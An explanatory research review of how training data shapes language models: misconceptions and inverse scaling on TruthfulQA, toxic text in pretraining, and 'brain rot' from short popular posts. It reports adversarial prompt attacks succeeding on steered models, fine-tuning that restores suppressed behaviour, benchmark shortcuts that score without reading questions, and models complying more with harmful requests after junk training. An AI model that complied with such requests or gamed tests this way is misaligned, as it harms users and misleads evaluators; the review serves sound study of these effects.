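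Answers to single questions show this more directly. After the conspiracy prompt, GPT-3 listed cancer, autism and several other conditions as effects of the sweetener aspartame. After the professor prompt, it answered that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems. This fits the view, described earlier, that a base model's answer depends on the kind of document it seems to be continuing. However, the researchers picked these examples to show variation, so they don't indicate how many of the model's false answers would become true under a different prompt.

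Making the output more random changed the results little. At a temperature of 1, larger models still did worse, whether the researchers took one sample or drew 20 and kept the most probable. Keeping the most probable sample was unlikely to help, because the most probable answer is often a common misconception.

### Gopher and other models that broke the trend

DeepMind's Gopher models, from late 2021, allow a cleaner comparison of size. DeepMind trained every version on the same dataset for the same number of tokens, so the versions differed only in parameter count and the extra computation that a larger model needs. It tested them on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question, where random guessing would score 22.6%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three of the setups DeepMind tried.

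| Parameters | Choices hidden, standard prompt | Choices shown | Choices shown, with ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 22.5 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| 7.1 billion | 25.3 | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| 280 billion | 27.3 | 29.5 | 43.7 |

Larger Gopher models did better in all three setups, so inverse scaling on misconceptions does not hold for every base model. But the gains without examples were small. In the first column, a 200-fold increase in parameters raised the score by about five percentage points, and with 817 questions, chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 points. The score rose much more in the last column, to 43.7%, but Lin and colleagues had advised against putting TruthfulQA questions in the prompt as examples because they suspected it would overstate a model's truthfulness. Ten solved questions may teach the model what correct answers on this test tend to look like.

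It is uncertain why Gopher differed from GPT-3. Lin and colleagues point out that Gopher's developers had filtered its training text more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. DeepMind suggested that the other families' scores might also have started to rise with more parameters, and that GPT-3 did worse because the questions were chosen against it. Nobody tested these explanations by changing the data or the question set while holding the rest fixed. DeepMind had assembled Gopher's training data about a year before the benchmark came out, so Gopher had not seen the answers.

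In a related test, the Gopher models had to check claims without being given any evidence. Larger models were better at telling supported claims from refuted ones, and the largest got 78% right. But their ability to tell refuted claims from those that lacked enough information stopped improving at around a billion parameters. DeepMind concluded that the larger models were better fact-checkers because they knew more facts, and saw no sign that they understood misinformation more deeply.

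Anthropic trained base models of the same period to answer as they would after a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless replies. After this training, scores rose with size among the larger models. Lin and colleagues report that scores fell with size when the training was left out, as they did for GPT-3. Improvement with size in a chatbot may therefore depend on its post-training.

Even for models that improved, progress looked slow at first. Lin and colleagues extrapolated the trend for InstructGPT, an early post-trained version of GPT-3, and calculated that a model with 100 billion billion parameters would still score only 48% on the multiple-choice test. Actual progress was faster, as they had said it probably would be.

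### The search for other cases

TruthfulQA is a single test designed to expose a particular weakness. To find out how common inverse scaling is, researchers ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won third prizes. The organisers gave no higher prizes, partly because many tasks did not sufficiently demonstrate real-world consequences.

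"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" sorts by likely cause the winning tasks from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Only one falls under "unwanted imitation", the category in which the paper also places TruthfulQA. That task, Modus Tollens, tests a simple form of logic. For example, if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John does not have a dog; so John does not have a pet. The conclusion follows, but people often get such problems wrong. Larger models did too, scoring near zero, while smaller models scored near 100%.

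This is weaker evidence of copied human error than it appears. The right answer to every question in the set was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would score 100% without any reasoning. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. GPT-4, the newest model they tested, answered almost every question correctly.

They also discuss Codex, an OpenAI model trained on programs. Larger versions wrote more correct code, whether or not the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, but the gap between their results on clean and buggy prompts was wider. Buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, and a better predictor learns this pattern.

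In several winning tasks, the instruction conflicted with a familiar piece of text. Memo Trap asks the model to end a well-known saying with a different word, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to give the usual ending, and GPT-4 scored below chance. Repeating a proverb differs from believing a falsehood, but the mechanism is similar because in both cases the model produces the common wording instead of the wanted answer.

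### Trends that turn around

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested all 11 winning tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. They also cite earlier work that found this U shape on TruthfulQA.

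Their explanation, which they call speculative, is that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor, so they score worse than chance. The largest models can ignore the distractor and do the real task. For a misconception such as the one about broken mirrors, the distractor would be recalling what people usually say, and the real task would be working out what actually happens when a mirror breaks.

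This does not contradict the earlier loss calculation, which assumed that the context gives no clue to the answer. A larger model may recognise that a question looks like part of a quiz about myths, where the next sentence usually corrects the error.

On Modus Tollens, one of the six tasks where accuracy fell and then recovered as models grew, the largest PaLM was still less accurate than the smallest. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on all four tasks that had kept getting worse. When Wei and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning, Modus Tollens scores were almost perfect at every size. Part of the apparent effect of scale therefore depended on how the researchers posed the question.

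### Guessing the answers without the questions

Much of the later evidence relies on multiple-choice scores because they are easy to collect, but the correct answer can sometimes be guessed from the choices alone. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several of a question's wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so rejecting any option that resembled another worked well.

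The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they argue that past models had probably not exploited the flaw much, since nearly all of them scored higher with two choices than with the original, longer list. This argument is not very convincing, because random guessing scores 50% with two choices and 20% or less with five or six. A model could have exploited the flaw in the old version and still scored higher on the new one.

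The new version also contains surface clues to which answers are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without access to the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Negation was the strongest clue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones.

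Namjoo and colleagues recognise that some of this is hard to avoid. The correct answer to a question that invites a myth is often "No". Still, a model that had only become more likely to answer "No" would score better on this test without having learned anything more about the topics it covers, such as mirrors or goldfish.

They also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a model with about four billion parameters, trained to choose between answers without seeing the questions, got 83% right. Some of the 33 points above chance may reflect medical facts rather than flaws in the test, since a model can use such facts to reject the answer that coughing stops a heart attack, whatever the question was. The six-feature classifier uses no medical information, so its 68.9% is better evidence of a flaw in the test.

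*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), a study of multiple-choice tests, found that larger models tend to do better than smaller ones when they see only the answer choices. If the same is true of TruthfulQA, part of any improvement with size could come from better guessing based on these clues. Namjoo and colleagues partly address this problem with a reduced set of 476 pairs, on which their six features do barely better than chance.

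Newer benchmarks can have the same problem. MedHallu, a medical test from 2025, pairs correct research conclusions with false ones written by a model. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier ranked a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one 82% of the time on MedHallu and 72% of the time on TruthfulQA, so the newer test gave it more clues.

TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so models trained on web text collected since then may have learned the answers. The benchmark's creators also note that developers may target TruthfulQA, or questions inspired by it, during post-training. Such training could make models more truthful in general, or only on these well-known myths. New questions about less famous misconceptions would help show which.

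### Where models stand now

By January 2025 the largest general-purpose models were no longer the least truthful, and the models that scored highest on TruthfulQA were often the most capable overall. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* judges the strongest model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be probably close to human level on the two-choice version, although there was no human score for that version.

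Later scores are difficult to compare. Namjoo and colleagues cite a public leaderboard from May 2026 on which the best TruthfulQA result was 66.9%, by Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. That model has eight billion parameters, so the leaderboard is very unlikely to rank the strongest systems of 2026. The top score is also slightly below the six-feature classifier's score on the two-choice version, which the classifier achieved without reading the questions, although the two scores come from different kinds of test.

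The benchmark's creators report that larger base models now seem to perform better and that the inverse trend no longer holds. They are unsure whether this is true of the new two-choice version, or of carefully graded written answers to questions asked without examples. They also found that base models did substantially worse on the benchmark than chat models that had similar scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that much of the gain comes from post-training.

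Recent base models were also trained on different text from GPT-3, so better scores among them can't be attributed to size alone. Of the experiments above, the 2021 Gopher comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of size, and it found a modest improvement on multiple-choice questions. A modern equivalent would train base models of several sizes on the same text, have them answer new questions in their own words, and grade the answers for both truth and usefulness. If the answers were graded only for truth, a small model could again score well by giving uninformative answers.

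## Does hateful text in the training data make a model hateful?

A model that repeats a popular misconception may be copying what most writers say, but hateful writing makes up only very roughly 5% of web pages. A base model that matched its training text would therefore produce it rarely, and mostly in the contexts where people do. Experiments on base models broadly support this, and find that more toxic training text leads to more toxic output. It is much less clear that removing this text produces a better-behaved assistant, because a model may need to train on some hateful text to recognise it.

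### Toxic endings to harmless sentences

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had base models continue the first halves of 100,000 web sentences from OpenWebText, the public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt. Perspective API, an automatic detector, estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

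GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the harmless prompts, and GPT-3 for 50%. GPT-1, an earlier model trained on books, had the highest rate, at 60%. For toxic prompts, the rates ranged from 82% to 90%.

Because the 48% refers to at least one toxic result in 25 tries, the rate per try is much lower. If every try had the same independent chance p, then

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48

which gives a p of about 2.6%. The real average is probably higher, since some prompts provoke toxic text far more often than others, and several toxic continuations of one prompt count only once.

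The prompts were also unusual. Toxic sentences are rare online, so the researchers took equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, and half of the full sentences scored at least 0.5. Usually only one part of a sentence was toxic, so many of the harmless prompts were openings that a person had finished with something toxic. Some of the harmless openings that led every model to toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase, such as "full of". The 48% therefore overstates how often GPT-2 would turn abusive after an ordinary sentence.

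GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in this test, yet their rates were almost the same. Gehman and colleagues suggest that this is because OpenAI designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's.

A toxicity detector flagged 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data, even though OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities. At least 63,000 documents in the data had been shared in communities that Reddit has since banned or restricted. News sites with poor reputations for accuracy had a larger share of toxic documents than reliable ones, so filtering out the least reliable sites would also remove some of the toxic text.

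To test whether the text causes the behaviour, the researchers continued pretraining GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents. The toxicity rate after harmless prompts fell from 48% to 23% when the documents were non-toxic, and rose to 77% when they were toxic. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between different models, because both versions started from the same GPT-2 and differed only in the added text.

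The prompt still mattered a great deal. CTRL, another model in the test, takes a label specifying the kind of source to imitate. With the Wikipedia label and no prompt, it wrote much less toxic text than the other models. With the same label, it produced toxic text at least once for 44% of the harmless prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 50% under its web label.

### What a toxicity filter removes along with the abuse

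If toxic training text makes a model toxic, filtering it out before training should reduce toxic output. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this in a study that trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters. They used Perspective API to score the documents in C4 for toxicity, removed those above a chosen score, and trained a new model on the rest. In one case they removed the least toxic documents instead. The table shows percentage changes from a model trained on all of C4.

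| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

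The strictest filter halved toxic output, but it discarded 39% of the text and made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Most of the drop in recognition came from two of the four tests, which used deliberately difficult examples. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the harder of these, but by less than two points on the other two tests. Fine-tuning every model on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text before testing did not make up for what the filter had removed.

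Having less text could alone explain the weaker performance on general questions, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Quantity probably isn't the whole explanation, since the model that lost the least toxic 8% of its text improved. But the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs, and chance could account for differences of one or two percent.

The same detector chose the documents and graded the output, so any politely worded hatred it misses stays in the training data and also goes uncounted in what the model writes. The detector can also flag harmless text, as C4's list of "bad" words did. Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that such detectors overestimate toxicity in sentences that merely mention a minority.

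Longpre and colleagues also filtered for "quality" by removing the documents that looked least like Wikipedia, books and similar sources, and toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. Books partly explain this, because they are well edited but contain a lot of profanity and sex. Removing books from The Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2%. Removing its chat logs, emails and subtitles changed it by only 0.4%, but these made up just over 1% of the collection.

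Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and rely on later methods to curb toxic output, though they did not test the two steps together.

### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of the Olmo-1B design, with about one billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The posts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of each training set, and the sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained two models on each mixture.

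As expected, the base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose from 0% to 20%. They also got better at judging whether a statement was toxic. General ability hardly changed. With equal amounts of training text, accuracy on MMLU was 31.2% without 4chan text and 32.8% with 20% 4chan text, where guessing scores 25%.

The researchers' explanation depends on how a model represents concepts. As it processes text, a model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts correspond to directions in that space, so moving the point one way might make the text more toxic and moving it another way might make it more formal. There are more concepts than dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with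 any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with a length of 1. The product is 0 when two directions are at right angles and 1 or −1 when they lie along the same line.

Suppose a model was trained on too little abusive text to separate toxicity from religion, so its directions for the two overlap by 0.8. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from religion, and its writing about religion might become incoherent. If the overlap were 0.1, the same push would hardly affect that writing.

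Li and colleagues first tested the idea in a toy model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and the gap shrank as they added examples. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on very clean text will have a badly entangled representation of toxicity.

The evidence from the larger models is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate toxic from harmless statements using the activity of one small component of the model at a time. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none. More importantly, more of its components separated the two kinds of statement especially well. Toxicity was therefore easier to detect inside that model, but the probes do not measure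 how much the direction for toxicity overlaps with the directions for other concepts.

Steering shifts the activity of 30 of the best-performing components away from toxicity while the model writes, without changing any parameters. The shift can be weak, medium or strong. Li and colleagues compared steering with a prompt asking for respectful language, instruction tuning, and preference training (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

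The toxicity tests used 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and benign statements about 13 demographic groups. Each cell in the table gives the toxicity scores on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, in that order, followed by the loss on ordinary web text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better for all three numbers.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
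|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 46.1 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respect | 32.1 / 31.0 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 24.8 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 20.1 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 20.4 / 2.72 | 8.2 / 14.3 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 7.1 / 3.23 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 / 28.0 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 25.8 / 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 / 29.7 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 13.0 / 2.73 |

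Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each of the six treatments, it was less toxic on both sets of prompts than the clean model given the same treatment. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. With more 4chan text, the steered model's toxicity rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model.

Strong steering produced the lowest scores, 2.6 and 7.1, but it also raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23. This means the model typically gave the correct next token only about 54% of the probability it had given it before. A drop that large would probably make the model's writing noticeably worse.

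Comparing models with similar losses is fairer. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering had losses of 2.85 and 2.88. The 4chan model did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, the 4chan model also did much better on ToxiGen than the clean model with medium steering, and about as well on RealToxicityPrompts, with a somewhat lower loss. So the 4chan data made steering more effective on ToxiGen but made little or no difference on RealToxicityPrompts.

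The preference-training result is more persuasive. After the same training, the 4chan model scored much lower than the clean model on both tests, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. Preference training is also closer to ordinary practice, because developers already use it on chatbots. Instruction tuning gave the 4chan model a much smaller advantage.

Li and colleagues also attacked four models with 200 automatically constructed prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded about 80% of the time on both the clean model and the 4chan model. Strong steering cut the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. With only 200 prompts, that 7.5-point gap could be due to chance.

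Li and colleagues overstate their findings when they call them a definitive answer to whether toxic data should be filtered. Their models had only about a billion parameters and little training by current standards. All the added text came from one forum, and they did not train a comparison model with civil forum posts added, so the effect might come partly from informal conversation. They scored the output with an automatic detector, which Gehman and colleagues found agreed with human judgments on only 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output. Li and colleagues themselves advise developers to find the right proportion of toxic data by experiment instead of adopting their 10%.

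### Labelling toxic text instead of removing it

A developer can also keep toxic text in the training data and label it. The label indicates what kind of text follows, which nothing did in the earlier example of a popular misconception. If abusive posts always follow one label and civil posts another, the model can learn to write both, and the developer can then always supply the civil label.

In an early experiment, Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 on text with toxicity labels, and the rate of toxic text after harmless prompts fell only from 48% to 44%. Training instead on only non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%.

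Li and colleagues tested two methods, developed by Prabhumoye and colleagues, that label text throughout pretraining. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each text, and the other adds a statement of whether the text is toxic. On ToxiGen, the models trained with these methods scored 22.0 and 19.0, about half the clean model's 41.4. On RealToxicityPrompts, they scored 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly better than the clean model's 31.2. The labels may work less well when the prompt itself leads towards abuse, as happened with CTRL's Wikipedia label.

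Other researchers have built the desired behaviour into pretraining more broadly. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite Korbak and colleagues' 2023 work on pretraining with human preferences as an example. The methods they mention include toxicity labels and training that uses human feedback. The aim is for the model to learn from the start which text people prefer, instead of first learning to imitate everything and being corrected later.

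In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues score web text for safety, use synthetic data to place harmful material in a new context, and add examples of refusals and moral education. They also tag harmful text during pretraining, which can help steer the model as it writes. This is a compromise between filtering and the approach of Li and colleagues, because the model still learns about harmful material but sees it with a warning or an explanation.

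### Why facts are easier to filter out than habits

Filtering has worked much better for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about biology related to bioweapons, which they chose as a safer stand-in for dangerous instructions. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and they saw no damage to unrelated abilities.

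They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of it. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models that had first learned the material and then had post-training to suppress it. Suppressed knowledge is easy to recover, but a model that never saw the material has to learn it from the beginning.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, both Li and colleagues and *Safety Pretraining* found that models whose developers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. In their own tests of the *Safety Pretraining* models, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and that attacks with examples of the unwanted behaviour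 in the prompt still worked.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between a model's knowledge and its tendencies. Few documents explain precisely which mutations help a virus spread through the air, and a model is unlikely to work this out from the rest of its training data. A model doesn't need such specific facts to insult someone or comply with a harmful request. Even if a filter has removed the worst forums, a model trained on novels, arguments and news reports already has the words and attitudes it needs to be abusive.

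They present this as speculation, and no experiment here applied both kinds of filter to otherwise identical models. The idea is compatible with Longpre and colleagues' finding that their filters reduced toxic output. Those tests measured how often a model produced abuse by default, and nobody tried to undo the filters' effect with further training.

Even with the biology filter, the models could use the removed information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could supply it.

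Rathi and Radford tried filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as the unwanted subject. One version left medical words visible but didn't train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank placeholder. In models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering became more effective with size. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with placeholders. It needed about 1/30 of the computation to match a model trained with whole documents removed.

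They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. This seems to conflict with the 4chan experiment, because here a model that knew less about the unwanted subject was easier to control.

Rathi and Radford argue that toxic text is harder to identify than medical questions are to refuse. To refuse medical questions, the model only needs to detect words it never learned to predict, whereas the words in toxic text also appear in harmless sentences. A follow-up test fits this explanation. The filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as unfiltered models could, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

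### Recognising hatred without expressing it

A model needs to make fine distinctions to deal sensibly with hatred. The same slur may be part of an attack, evidence quoted in a court report, or a word that members of a group use among themselves. A model that has seen very little abuse may treat all three alike and either refuse to discuss the court report or fail to notice the attack.

During pretraining, a model's ability to recognise hatred tends to grow along with its tendency to express it. To predict the next post in an abusive thread, the model has to recognise the thread as abusive and give abuse a high probability, and the training objective rewards both. Consistent with this, Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text reduced both the ability and the tendency, and Li and colleagues found that adding it increased both.

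Later training can separate recognizing toxic text from producing it, because it rewards something other than matching the text. Without preference training, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, even though it recognized toxic text better. After preference training it was less toxic than the clean model, presumably because it had a clearer internal distinction between toxic and non-toxic text that the training could use.

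However, this restraint may not last. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that preference training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic text without removing it, and narrow fine-tuning can bring unwanted traits back. Developers therefore have more reason to filter if they release a base model, or a model that users can freely retrain, than if they control the finished assistant. For a model meant to help moderators find abuse, Longpre and colleagues recommend removing some of the least toxic text rather than the most toxic.

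## Does shallow, popular text make a model reason worse?

Oxford chose "brain rot" as its word of the year for 2024 because of concern about what large amounts of shallow online text do to people. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They found that models trained on short, popular Twitter posts reasoned worse than models trained on long posts that nobody had responded to. But they started with models already trained as assistants, and training such models further does some damage even with ordinary web pages.

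### Two definitions of junk

The researchers drew on a million public posts. Under their engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and, in the latest revision of the paper, no interactions.

For the other definition, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each post as junk or high quality, regardless of its popularity. Junk included conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about holidays or relationships. Human reviewers agreed with 76% of the labels in a sample. The labels barely correlated with popularity (0.065) but correlated moderately with length (0.46), so the two definitions selected quite different posts.

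The control posts may not have been very thoughtful either. About 14% of them were exact duplicates, compared with 5% of the short, popular posts. According to the paper, the posts were collected in 2010, when Twitter limited posts to 140 characters. English prose averages about four characters per token, so unless that date is wrong, a post with over 100 tokens must have been mostly links, tags or odd strings.

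The experiment used four instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each went through continual pretraining (further next-token training) on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, repeated three times. The researchers varied the share of junk from 0% to 100%. They then instruction-tuned every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, and did the same to the original models for comparison.

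### Results as the share of junk rose

The table shows how Meta's Llama 3 8B scored under the engagement definition. The science questions are at grade-school level, and the model was prompted to think step by step. The long-context tasks require it to find or combine information scattered through about 4,000 tokens. For the last row, GPT-4o graded how far the model complied with harmful requests, so a lower score is better.

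| Test | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding the commonest words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| All long-context tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Harmful compliance | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

Science scores fell steadily as the share of junk rose. Harmful compliance jumped between 20% and 50% junk and then levelled off.

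Sensational content did less damage. The science score was 76.6 with high-quality posts and 67.7 with only junk, but it was 77.6 with a mixture of 80% junk and 20% high-quality posts, so that 20% was enough to prevent the loss. The quality of the posts hardly affected harmful compliance, which scored 83.8 after high-quality posts and 84.4 after junk, both more than 20 points worse than with no posts.

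Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four models. It scored 14.9 points lower on the science questions with short, popular posts than with control posts, while the other three, all Alibaba Qwen models, lost between 3.9 and 6.7. On the long-context tasks, the losses ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3 4B to 20.2 for the smallest model. Xing and colleagues report that the effect on reasoning and long-context tests averaged more than 0.3 standard deviations across the four models, but an average over four models that differ this much is very imprecise.

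They also tried Llama 3 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Without the step-by-step prompt, its score on the science questions fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after training on junk, while the 8B model's fell from 47.5 to 41.6. On an easier set, it lost 2.3 points and the 8B model lost 7.5. Size seems to have helped with easy questions and made little difference on hard ones. But the 70B results are compared with the original model, not one trained on control posts, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with junk.

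### Skipped steps

When the junk-trained Llama model got a science question wrong, it had usually answered without reasoning. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort the wrong answers by type, and in one count 74.8% of 501 failures showed no thinking. They call this "thought-skipping" and suggest the model learned it because the posts it trained on were short and fragmentary.

The model could be imitating a style of writing, with its underlying ability intact. A model just trained on tens of thousands of one-line posts might answer in one line. To test this, the researchers showed the model a critique of its failed answer and asked for a new answer. The model made more errors than before when it wrote the critique itself, but six rounds of critiques from GPT-4o-mini reduced thought-skipping to roughly the original model's level. The researchers reasonably take the failure of self-criticism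 as a sign of deeper damage, but the success with GPT-4o-mini is hard to interpret because its critiques also pointed out errors of fact and logic.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 4.6 points lower on the same science questions after training on junk than after training on the control posts. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap was 14.9 points. Skipped steps can't explain the 4.6-point gap, because that version of the test didn't ask for any. So junk training probably did make the model somewhat worse at choosing the right answer, but much of the 14.9-point gap came from its failure to write out its reasoning.

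Some of the long-context loss was also a failure to follow instructions. The gap between the control and junk models on those tasks fell from 51 points to 19 after the final instruction tuning. The gap did not shrink on the science questions without step-by-step reasoning.

### Popularity and length have different effects

The engagement definition combines two properties, so the researchers also tested each alone. The table shows how much worse Llama 3 8B did after training on junk posts than after training on the matching control posts.

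| Test | Short rather than long | Popular rather than ignored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, step by step | 10.0 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Long-context tasks | 16.9 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Harmful compliance | 28.6 | 6.4 | 20.8 |

Popularity was a better indicator of the effect than length only on the science questions, but in the paper's abstract the claim appears without this qualification. Length mattered more on the other two tests. The long-context result is the least surprising, since predicting a post of under 30 tokens gives a model no practice in using information from thousands of tokens earlier.

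The popularity result is more interesting because the training text doesn't include like counts, so popular posts must differ from ignored ones in their wording. It is unclear how. Junk posts under the combined definition had about as varied a vocabulary as the controls, but they were more negative in tone, slightly more toxic and more likely to use "I" or "me". Xing and colleagues treat these differences only as possible causes and did not test them by changing one at a time.

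### Ordinary web text also did damage

Harmful compliance rose from 61.4 to 68.0 even when Llama 3 trained on control posts alone. To measure how much damage any further training would do, the researchers added a run on C4, the cleaned web collection, and one on randomly chosen posts. Both used the same number of tokens and the same procedure.

| Text used for further training | Science questions | Long-context tasks | Harmful compliance |
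|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

On the science questions, training on C4 lowered the model's score by 10.6 points and training on junk lowered it by 20.0, so ordinary web pages did about half as much damage as junk. The same was true of harmful compliance, and C4 did little harm only on the long-context tasks. The authors reply, correctly, that the junk model still did considerably worse than the C4 model. With 1,172 science questions, the 9.4-point gap between them is too large to be luck in which questions the test included. But the fall from 77.2 to 57.2 doesn't measure the effect of junk alone, because ordinary web pages also lowered the score.

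Results from random posts further support the distinction between popularity and length. About half the posts in the collection had 30 tokens or fewer, but under 3% had more than 500 interactions, so a random sample contains mostly short posts, few of them popular. Training on this sample hurt the long-context score badly but did no more harm than C4 on the science questions.

The results also depend on the choice of control posts. In the version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* submitted to a 2026 conference, control posts could have up to 500 interactions. A model trained only on control posts has a harmful-compliance score of 77.6 on the paper's project page and 68.0 in the latest revision. The junk model's score stayed at 88.8, so the gap grew from 11.2 to 20.8 points. The gap on the science questions shrank a little. The revision also added the subtitle "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X". The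 Good Men Project's *AI Can Get 'Brain Rot' Like Humans Do* reports that the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling has accepted the paper.

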